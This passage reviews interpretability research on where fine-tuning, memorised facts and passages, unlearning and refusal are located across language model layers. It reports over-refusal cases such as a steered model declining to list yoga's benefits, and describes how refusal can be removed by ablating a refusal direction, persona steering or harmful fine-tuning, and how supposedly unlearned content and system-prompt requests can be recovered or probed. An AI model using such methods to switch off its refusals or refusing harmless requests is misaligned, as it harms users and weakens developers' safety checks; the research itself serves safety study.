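| Arithmetic problems | 0.894 | 0.708 |

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, mainly changes the output layer of Qwen3-14B, while supervised fine-tuning spreads its changes more evenly. But each method changed about 98% of the parameters, and the largest single shift in the output layer was only slightly bigger with reinforcement learning.

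### The layers that change most are often not the ones that matter most

A large weight change could be incidental to the new behaviour, and several experiments suggest that it often is. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned more than 1,000 models of roughly 7 billion parameters. Weights changed more in layers nearer the output, but weight change correlated most strongly with improved accuracy at a relative depth of 0.6. The correlation may not be causal, because some property of the training data could have produced both the weight change and the improvement.

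In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared where fine-tuning changed activations most with which components had the most effect on performance. They fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then scored the connections between components with a gradient-based approximation to patching. The 400 highest-scoring connections preserved at least 90% of performance on each task. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, but the important components clustered in a few layers that were mostly different from these. Actual patching supported the scores, since corrupting the chosen connections hurt performance much more than corrupting the same number of random ones.

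A more direct test is to train only some of the layers. Zhao and colleagues divided their models into fifths and added LoRA to different parts, with about the same number of trainable weights each time. On grade-school maths problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% with LoRA on one of the three middle fifths and 28% with LoRA on every layer. The gain was only about three percentage points in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. Training only the top fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. The top layers, which change most when every layer is trained, are thus a poor choice if only a few layers are to be trained.

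*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict, before any fine-tuning, which layers it will affect most. The paper uses CKA to compare a model's activations across its layers and identify *critical layers*, where the activations shift abruptly. It reports that these are the layers fine-tuning most readily modifies. A developer could use this prediction to see where change is likely, but would still have to test whether the new behaviour depends on those layers.

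*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined two small models fine-tuned on narrow subjects such as cake baking. The difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning pointed to words about the subject most clearly at the last layer, but adding that difference back in to steer the model worked best at the middle layer.

### How pretraining affects where a refusal ends up

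A model's earlier training also influences where fine-tuning puts a new behaviour. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* trained tiny two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with examples in the prompt showing which to copy. Under a balanced curriculum, the models saw both tasks equally often throughout. Under an imbalanced one, 90% of the early examples were copy-last, and the mix gradually moved to half and half. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to refuse one task and keep performing the other.

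Models from the balanced curriculum began refusing the permitted task too, particularly early in fine-tuning, while those from the imbalanced curriculum rarely did. The comparison covers only models that had learned both tasks, which included all 100 imbalanced models but only 22 of the 100 balanced ones. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average. In balanced models, accuracy fell to 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, so both tasks depended on that component. In imbalanced models, it fell to 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99% on copy-last, which ran mainly through the second layer's MLP. Refusal then relied on whichever of these components the tasks already used. A refusal trained into a shared component is therefore likely to extend to permitted tasks that use it.

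The networks in the paper have only two layers, and when one caption places refusal in "the last two layers", it is referring to the attention and MLP of the second. The caption therefore gives little support to the idea that fine-tuned behaviours sit late.

A second experiment pointed to the early layers instead. The researchers trained four-layer networks on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them to follow rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The networks broke the rules most often when the researchers blocked attention to the word that triggers a rule at the first layer, and progressively less often when they blocked it at later layers. Whether either result extends to full-size language models is unknown.

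### Choosing which layers to train or freeze

Even for ordinary tasks, the depth profile is an unreliable guide to where training is needed. Billa unfroze layers one group at a time from the output end, until the loss came within 5% of that of full fine-tuning. Mamba needed only its top two layers for next-token prediction, and BERT-base needed its top six for masked-word prediction. With SimCSE, both models needed every layer. Billa also compared LoRA on the layers that had changed most with LoRA on the same number of random layers. The high-change layers did better in five of six comparisons on Mamba, but on BERT the random layers did better for two of three objectives. Spreading the same number of trainable weights over all layers usually worked better than either, which conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' results on maths. A developer probably has to compare a few placements on the actual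 task.

Causal importance may be a better basis for deciding what to freeze. When Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest on one task, the model lost less performance on the other task than it otherwise would have.

Harmful fine-tuning removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B even when its lower layers were frozen. Freezing early layers to save memory or maintain general ability therefore doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve safety behaviour, and neither do small measured changes in those layers. A developer who trains only the late layers should run the same refusal tests afterwards as one who trains the whole model.

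## Removing stored facts and memorised passages

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge or an ability from a finished model. A developer might use it to remove a private fact or a copyrighted passage that the model recites word for word. Knowing which layers are involved ought to help, but some layers store the material and others only turn it into output. Researchers have a fairly detailed picture of how models store and output facts, but they disagree about which layers matter for whole passages.

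### How a model recalls one fact

In the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of", the name takes up several tokens, and attention in the first layers combines them at the name's last token. MLPs in the next few layers then add stored facts about James, including his sport, to the residual stream at that position. Researchers call this stage *lookup*. In later layers, attention heads carry the sport from the name to the final token, "of", and later MLPs help turn it into a high score for "basketball". This read-out stage is *extraction*.

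This account goes back to 2022, when Meng and colleagues used causal tracing and found large effects in early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. In 2023, Geva and colleagues described how these MLPs enrich the subject's vector before later layers extract an attribute from it, and Nanda and colleagues traced these stages for facts about athletes in Pythia-2.8B.

Guo and colleagues then looked for the lookup stage in three newer models, using their probes for an athlete's sport. Probe accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, and in layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Llama-3-8B (32 layers). Lookup therefore happens in roughly the first quarter of each model's layers. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the models represented the sport, but the researchers left them out of the lookup stage because they could have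 other functions.

### Editing a fact away from where tracing finds it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, changes one fact by altering one matrix in one MLP:

$$W' = W + uv^\top$$

ROME sets the vectors u and v so that the subject's name leads to a false answer, while outputs for other inputs change as little as possible. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing effects averaged over many facts are large around that layer.

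Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing also finds the best layer for each individual fact. If it does, the facts with the strongest tracing effect at layer 6 should be the easiest to edit there. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to install a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. One edit, for example, moved the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

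$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

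Those percentages partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the researchers fine-tuned the model to give the right answer even with noise hiding the subject, a task that closely imitates causal tracing. Tests on GPT-2 XL and on a second set of facts supported the same conclusion.

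Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. For many facts, tracing found the largest effect at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a related method normally edit (layers 4 to 9), yet edits inside that range worked. They hypothesise that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. They also point out a difficulty with this hypothesis: swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages the model, so the layers are clearly not interchangeable.

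If they are right, changing a model's answer is easy at almost any depth, but the original fact may still be stored in the model. The rewrite score cannot detect this because it measures only how likely the model now is to give the false answer.

### Removing the lookup or only the read-out

Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer could still be recovered. They used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, and general facts from CounterFact, which Hase and colleagues also used. In each of the three models, they fine-tuned only selected components, training the model to drop or change some facts while keeping the rest and still predicting ordinary text.

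One selection consisted of the MLPs in the lookup stage. CounterFact's answers are too varied for a simple probe, so for that dataset the researchers first found the components that directly raised the right answer's score, then the MLPs that affected the answer through those components. For comparison, they made selections of the same size at random and by causal tracing and attribution patching, which both rank components by their effect on the output. They also trained all MLPs and the whole model.

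The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport after unlearning every basketball player. The multiple-choice test offered four sports, so guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad exam used to check for general damage.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Facts to keep | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
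| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the facts appeared fully forgotten on the original prompt, but the model still picked the right sport in about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs produced forgetting that carried over much better to the multiple-choice format. However, all the forgotten athletes play basketball and none of the others do, so a model could pass both tests by never answering "basketball". A score of 11%, well below chance, fits that explanation.

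In a harder task that avoids this shortcut, the researchers took 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and assigned each one a wrong sport, chosen at random from the other two. On the multiple-choice test, the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often with lookup edits than with causal tracing or whole-model training.

They then tried to recover the original answers by fine-tuning each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. Models edited at the components chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the original answers, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so the 20% is not evidence of recovery.

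Probes showed a similar difference inside the models. The researchers trained the probes on athletes whose sport they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits chosen by output effects, the probes detected the original sport in the early layers with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. After lookup edits, they detected the original sport far less often and detected the new sport in earlier layers.

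In the two-stage picture, an edit to extraction alone leaves the fact recoverable because the early MLPs still write "basketball" into the stream at James's name. Only the route from there to the answer has changed, and a multiple-choice question may use a different route. Retraining can also repair the old route, and because many athletes share it, relearning the sports of some would restore the answers for others. An edit to lookup changes what enters the stream, so little of the fact is left to extract, even through a different or repaired route.

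This is stronger evidence against choosing layers by output effects than for choosing the lookup layers in particular. In the retraining test, edits to the whole model, to all MLPs and to random components were competitive with lookup edits. In Gemma-2-9B, probes showed that edits to the whole model and to all MLPs also disturbed the stored sport about as well as lookup edits did. The selections are also less distinct than the explanation suggests. For one set of CounterFact edits, causal tracing selected 36% of the lookup weights and 30% of the extraction weights.

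The researchers also learned little from retraining when the facts were not about sports. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7% of the old answers, whichever components they had trained. They also mention a less successful attempt on the same principle by Hong and colleagues (2024), who targeted the MLPs that held traces of supposedly removed knowledge but found no practical way to erase those traces.

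### Evidence that lower layers store memorised passages

To recite a passage, a model must make dozens of correct predictions in a row, so there may be no single lookup to remove. Researchers usually count a passage as memorised if the model, given its opening tokens, reproduces the continuation exactly. In these tests the model always picks its most probable next token.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that, by this definition, GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model, had memorised 442 of the 13,450 passages they tested. Each passage had 50 opening tokens and a 50-token continuation. They computed the gradient of the loss on the continuation for every weight. The gradients for memorised passages were more concentrated in the lower layers than those for passages the model had not memorised. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out,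 and it attends mostly to rare words. Recitation can depend heavily on such words. In one passage, replacing the word "email" with a random token made the model go wrong 45 tokens earlier, although the word was about 20 tokens before the start of the continuation.

The researchers then unlearned the passages by raising the loss on them while holding the model's predictions on other passages steady. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked slightly better than training all of them, while training a random 0.1% did not work. A small set of weights is therefore enough, but this doesn't show that they have to come from the lower layers, because the researchers selected them from the whole model. They also describe memorisation as spread over several layers, and patching in the same model pointed to other components.

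Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed memorisation through training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared *recited* passages, which occur more than five times in the training data, with *recollected* ones, which occur at most five times. For each passage they estimated how much a given update to the weights changed its loss:

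$$I = -\,\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi, u)$$

Here u is the part of the update that comes from one source, such as a single training passage, and Φ is the gradient of the test passage's loss, averaged over the step. A negative value means this part of the update made the test passage easier to recite. The sum splits exactly by layer, which shows where in the model the learning happens.

In Pythia-1B, the update from a memorised passage aligned more closely with the direction that lowers the passage's own loss than the update from an unmemorised passage did. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorised. Most of this alignment came from the lower layers, where the memorised passages were also most sensitive to weight changes.

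Updates from other training data also tended to undo recited passages, mainly in layers 0 to 3, but left recollected passages largely unaffected. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited passages need many repetitions because the rest of training keeps overwriting them. If this overwriting continues after pretraining, fine-tuning on unrelated text might weaken recited passages more than recollected ones. However, the experiments stop at pretraining, and the overwriting was weaker in larger models.

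To test whether these weights cause recitation, the researchers set the most influential ones to zero. In Pythia-1B, removing as few as 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings stopped the model from reciting any of the 64 memorised passages in the sample. The smaller removals raised the loss on other passages by less than 0.1. Similar removals worked in the models they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. The influence scores were not reliable for the input embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). They ranked weights there very highly, but removing those weights damaged both recitation and ordinary prediction.

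In models of up to a billion parameters, removing a single attention head was nearly enough to stop recitation. Without head 0 in layer 0, Pythia-1B could recite only 6 of the 64 passages. The loss on other passages rose by 0.25, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 22%, so the head also helps the model predict other text. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

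These results are striking for such small interventions, but the researchers chose the weights using the same 64 passages they tested on. They did not establish whether other prompts could still make the model produce the text.

### Evidence for late attention and for distributed storage

An experiment on attention suggests that the later layers matter for recitation instead. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) made each token attend only to itself in one layer at a time, leaving the MLPs unchanged. They tested GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. In the last quarter of the layers (from layer 18 of 24 in GPT-Neo 1.3B), the change sharply reduced recitation and hardly affected scores on several benchmarks. Recitation fell less in larger models.

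In early layers, the same change stopped recitation by breaking the model, which left benchmark scores no better than chance. The experiment therefore cannot show whether early layers store passages. Menta and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how far a change at one layer can spread. These bounds allow an early disturbance to grow as later layers process it, but they don't prove that it will.

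Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If a disturbance left each of 50 tokens with an independent 98% chance of being right, the model would reproduce the whole continuation only 36% of the time. Menta and colleagues partly address this by also counting individual matching tokens. Still, the explanation that late layers help to recite passages fits their result at least as well as the explanation that late layers store them. The method also removes nothing from the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could run it with normal attention again.

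Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubt that models keep memorised passages in a separate store. They trained pairs of Pythia models from the same checkpoint on nearly the same data, adding new passages to the data for only one model in each pair. The other model was a near-copy that had not been trained on those passages, a control that rarely exists for pretrained models.

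In the 160-million-parameter pair, the control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without having memorised the passages. The researchers then copied activations into the control from the model that had memorised them. Copying the last layer's residual stream made the control produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, but no patch at a single location could reliably make it produce four in a row. They also patched only the input to an attention or MLP component and let the control's own weights process it. For most components, this achieved more than half the effect of copying the output too. This suggests that much of the memorising model's recall used computations that the control had also learned from other text.

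Patching between prompts gave similar results. Many memorised tokens depended on nearby text, such as a verb that needed an object or a bracket that needed closing, and not on the opening of the passage. Huang and colleagues conclude that models memorise part of a passage and fill in the rest with ordinary language ability, which would make clean removal very difficult. But their results leave open a particular role for the lower layers, since the components that differed most between the two models were the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4.

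Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, found that memorised wrong labels were stored across many layers. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks after giving 15% of the training examples wrong labels, which the models had to memorise. Then they replaced some layers with layers from a model trained on the correct labels, or reset the layers and retrained them on correctly labelled examples. Changing any one layer usually reversed less than 15% of the memorisation. In two tasks they examined closely with OPT-125m, reversing all of it required changing 7 to 10 layers. The most important layers varied by task, and deeper layers mattered more where the model generalised well. A wrong label is much simpler to memorise than a paragraph, so these layer counts may not apply to memorised passages.

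### Why these studies disagree

The studies differ in what they count as memorised as well as in how they look for it.

| Study | Memorised material | Method | Where it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | 50-token continuations, many of them code | Gradients, selective fine-tuning | Lower layers, with some spread |
| Eichin and colleagues | 32-token continuations, without code | Influence of updates, zeroing weights | Lower layers, with some spread |
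| Menta and colleagues | 32- or 50-token continuations | Bypassing attention | Last quarter |
| Huang and colleagues | New passages added in training | Patching between prompts and models | Many layers |
| Dankers and Titov | Wrong labels | Swapping and retraining layers | Most layers |

The kind of text explains some of this. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained small image-recognition networks to classify memorised passages from the attention patterns of three Pythia models. The networks separated two groups well. *Guessed* passages have a continuation that is largely predictable from the opening, such as text with repetitions or a fixed template, and the networks recognised them mainly by attention in the lower layers. *Recalled* passages are the rest, and for these the last layers were most informative. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, the signal peaked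 at layer 6 for guessed passages and at the final layer for recalled ones. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' data were code, which is often easy to guess, and suggest that this is why that study pointed to the lower layers.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive passages and still found the strongest signs of memorisation in the lower layers, though their filter may have missed some guessable text. The methods also differ, since Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention, whereas Eichin and colleagues found that memorised passages aligned most strongly with their own updates in the MLPs. And like a probe, a classifier that recognises a type of passage from late attention doesn't show that late attention causes the recitation.

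Gradients can also identify the wrong layers. Dankers and Titov tested their methods by forcing models to memorise in two known layers out of 12. Swapping and retraining layers almost always identified a correct one. Gradients did so only a little over 60% of the time, and for Pythia they barely beat guessing, which would succeed 17% of the time. This doesn't refute Eichin and colleagues, who used a more elaborate gradient measure and supported their findings by removing weights, but it is a reason not to choose layers from gradients alone.

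The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that training stores much of a passage in the lower layers, but reciting it exactly also requires the upper layers. This would resemble lookup and extraction for facts. But none of these studies tested this explanation the way Guo and colleagues tested facts, by unlearning passages with equal numbers of lower-layer and upper-layer weights and then trying to recover the text.

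### Choosing layers and checking that the content is gone

Hiding a passage is also very different from removing it. Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M, including Stoehr and colleagues' selective fine-tuning. For each passage, they tried about a thousand variants of the original prompt, some starting or ending at a different token and others with a word replaced by a similar one. They recorded the longest run of memorised tokens that any variant produced.

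| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 19 tokens | 35 tokens | 31 tokens |
| Fine-tuning selected weights | 23 tokens | 36 tokens | 34 tokens |
| Removing neurons | 4 tokens | 14 tokens | 11 tokens |

With the two fine-tuning methods, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22% on the original prompts to 56% on altered versions of them. Removing neurons was more robust to the altered prompts, but the model often produced repetitive text in response to them. Some increase is inevitable when taking the best of a thousand attempts, but someone trying to extract a passage could also try that many times.

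A developer who wants to remove specific content could combine the better parts of these experiments:

1. Measure what the model knows before changing it. Ask for each fact in several formats, and start each passage from several points. If a similar model that never saw the material is available, test it too, because text that it can predict is not something unlearning can remove cleanly.

2. Pick candidate layers by looking for storage. For facts with a few possible answers, train a probe at every layer and choose the MLPs in the layers where its accuracy rises. For other facts, find the components that write the answer and trace back to the MLPs that supply them. For passages, the evidence doesn't justify restricting the search to one end of the stack, so rank weights across the whole model.

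3. Train several versions. One should use the chosen weights, another an equal number of random weights, and others all the MLPs and the whole model. Tune the learning rate for each, since Guo and colleagues found that the best value depended heavily on which components they trained. If whole-model training does as well in the later checks and causes no more damage, there is no reason to restrict the training to particular layers.

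4. Try to get the content out with prompts that played no part in the training. For facts, use paraphrases and multiple-choice questions. For passages, shift the starting point and replace words. Compare the scores with guessing. A score far below guessing is a warning, because the model may have learned to avoid an answer that it still recognises.

5. Look for facts inside the model. Train probes on facts that the unlearning left alone and apply them to the removed ones at every layer. If the old answer is still readable in early layers, the training has probably changed only the read-out. Passages have no short list of answers to probe for, so there the varied prompts have to do more of the work.

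6. Retrain the model on half of the removed items and test the other half, especially if outsiders will be able to fine-tune it. The halves must be independent. When Guo and colleagues changed every player of one sport to golf, retraining on half of them restored the rest completely, whichever components they had edited, because the model only had to learn that the whole group played the old sport.

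7. Check for damage with more than a multiple-choice exam. Test closely related facts, measure the loss on ordinary text and read some longer outputs. In Menta and colleagues' experiments, bypassing attention hurt tests of language understanding more than tests of reasoning, so a developer who ran only the reasoning tests would have underestimated the cost.

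## Where refusal is computed and expressed

Refusing a request, like recalling a fact, takes several steps. The model recognises that the request is harmful, forms a signal to refuse, and turns that signal into words such as "I cannot help with that". *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) adopts this three-stage division from Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025). Most studies measure one stage and call the result the location of refusal, so published locations range from a fifth of the way through the layers to the last few.

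### The refusal direction

The best-known result concerns the middle stage. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the chat-template tokens that come between the instruction and the reply. For each layer l and token position i, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

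$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This gives one candidate direction per layer and position. The researchers kept the candidate that affected refusal most while hardly changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

Removing this direction from the residual stream made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Apart from a drop on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, removing the direction lowered general benchmark scores by less than 1% on average, so it mostly affected refusal.

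These experiments show more about what controls refusal than about its depth in the model. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer but removed it at all layers at once, so only the addition test gives evidence about location. Their search also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might just correspond to the first word of a refusal, so it could not have selected a late read-out stage. In Qwen 72B, the chosen direction came from layer 62 of 80, just inside the limit.

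Arditi and colleagues say that the refusal direction's meaning is unclear, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing while the harmfulness signal remained, as it did in Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Attention probably links the two positions, since Arditi and colleagues found that the attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction normally attended to the instruction.

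### More than one direction

According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found that the single direction is one of many that can each control refusal, and that these directions form infinite families called "concept cones". They also showed that changing one direction can alter the effect of another, even when the two are at right angles.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or missing necessary details. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The researchers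 attribute this to a core of features shared by all refusals, plus features specific to each category that affect the style of the reply.

Both results are compatible with the original one, because a difference of means averages over the prompts used to compute it. The resulting direction can control refusal and still be a blend of several components.

### Safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified a contiguous band of middle layers that they consider crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. They compared pairs of prompts by measuring, at each layer, the cosine similarity between the two prompts' final-token vectors. Some pairs consisted of two normal questions, and others of one normal and one malicious question. Both kinds of pair were about equally similar in the first layers, but the mixed pairs became clearly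 less similar than the normal ones in the middle layers. This suggests that the model had begun to process malicious questions differently.

The gap gives only a rough range of layers. To find where that range starts and ends, the researchers used over-rejection, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as "How to kill the process?" As *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) explains, they assumed that scaling the safety layers' weights would change how often this happens. They scaled up the weights in a candidate band of layers and extended the band one layer at a time. Adding a layer that mattered for safety increased over-rejection, while adding an unrelated one diluted the effect.

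Baek's lecture slides on the paper list the final bands. The last column adds the layer from which Arditi and colleagues took their direction.

| Model | Safety layers | Relative depth | Layer of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 | 14 |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 0.33–0.61 | 10 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 | Not studied |

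In the three models that both groups studied, the direction comes from the upper end of the band. This is consistent with the band's layers separating harmful from harmless requests, and with the refusal signal being strong enough to use by the end of the band. But three models are too few to establish this, and the two groups' layer numbers may differ by one.

The gap did not appear in the base models, so Li, Yao and colleagues attribute the safety layers to safety training. But Lee and colleagues used probes and found much the same distinction in base models. Cosine similarity probably misses it because it compares whole vectors, while a probe can isolate a small difference. If so, safety training enlarges a distinction that already exists. For the same reason, equal similarity in the early layers doesn't show that the information is missing there, although *Understanding and Mitigating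 Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) draws that conclusion from a repeat of the comparison.

Recognition may also happen over several layers. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) examined the features that harmful prompts activate in Llama-3.1-8B. The features at layer 11 concerned fraud, dangerous instructions and hiding evidence, while those at layer 15 covered a broader range of policy violations, including abuse and hate. The two lists overlap a good deal, so this is modest evidence for a progression. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that a linear probe best separates malicious from benign prompts later still, at about two-thirds of the depth of three recent models.

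### From content to wording in Gemma-2-9B

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined three of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on harmful requests than on ordinary questions. At each layer, they tested whether refusal depended on the top 250 of these features. The intact model refused all 20 harmful test prompts. The table shows how the model responded without those features, as judged by another language model. A deflection changes the subject or the framing without outright refusing.

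| Layer | Relative depth | Examples of the features | Refused | Deflected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.21 | Step-by-step guides, chemical reactions | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.48 | Medication warnings, illegal drug transactions | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 31 | 0.74 | Apologies, safety warnings | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The features thus shift from representing the content of the request to representing the wording of the refusal. Intervening at layer 31 also changed how the model refused, with some replies switching from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request".

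The early part of this sequence is the least certain. The harmful prompts mostly asked for instructions, while many of the ordinary prompts asked for facts such as the speed of light. A feature for step-by-step guides could therefore reflect the form of the request and have little to do with harm. The sample was also small (25% of 20 prompts is five replies), and the experiment did not cover the layers in between.

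Khindkar and Povarova also studied questions about the model's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?", which Gemma usually declines to answer. At layer 20, the direction for these questions was about 75 degrees from the direction for harmful requests. Refusal in each category depended mainly on that category's own features. Removing the harmful-request features lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests to 55% on a phrase-matching measure, while the rate for questions about instructions stayed at 100%. When the features for questions about instructions were removed instead, the rate was 35% for those questions and 95% for harmful requests. Removing random features changed neither rate.

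At layer 31, removing the harmful-request features affected both categories. The researchers suggest that by this depth the features represent the act of refusing, which both categories share. But the effect on questions about instructions was barely distinguishable from zero (0.65 on a five-point compliance scale, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.35).

Another experiment shows that depth does not cleanly separate content from wording. The harmful-request direction already influences wording in the middle of the stack, even though the features for apologies appear later. The researchers added this direction at layer 20 while asking Gemma about its instructions. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but safety-related words and phrases rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for a random direction of equal size. Gemma normally called its system prompt confidential,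 but with the added direction it said that revealing the prompt would be "irresponsible and harmful".

### How a persona can block refusal

A model can also form a refusal signal and still not refuse. Zhong and Li studied this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a persona direction for compliance. Steering towards it reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. Much of the resulting output was neither a refusal nor harmful, including 56% of Llama's replies, which were typically incoherent or off-topic.

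They then tested whether removing the persona direction at a given layer would bring refusal back.

| Change to the steered model | Refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
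| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Removing the direction at layer 20 restored refusal almost to its original rate in both models. At layer 22 the recovery was still large, and the random control had no effect. Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a gate at layers 20 to 22, after the model has computed the refusal signal.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the steering took place at layer 20. Removing the direction at layer 20 cancels the steering as soon as it happens, and removing it at layer 18 comes too early to have any effect. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Removing the direction at layer 22 still reversed most of the steering's effect on refusal, but removing it at layer 24 left much of the effect in place. This suggests that later computation had already acted on the persona signal by then. Steering at other layers would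 show whether the window moves with the steering or the gate has a fixed location.

Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction to the steered models. Adding it at layer 22 raised the refusal rate to 42.8% in Llama and 69.6% in Qwen, whereas adding it at layer 14 gave only 2.6% and 23.0%. This fits a late gate, but they suspect the early intervention failed for a separate reason. In Llama, a safety classifier marked 98.1% of the replies as unsafe, while a second judge found almost no harmful information in them.

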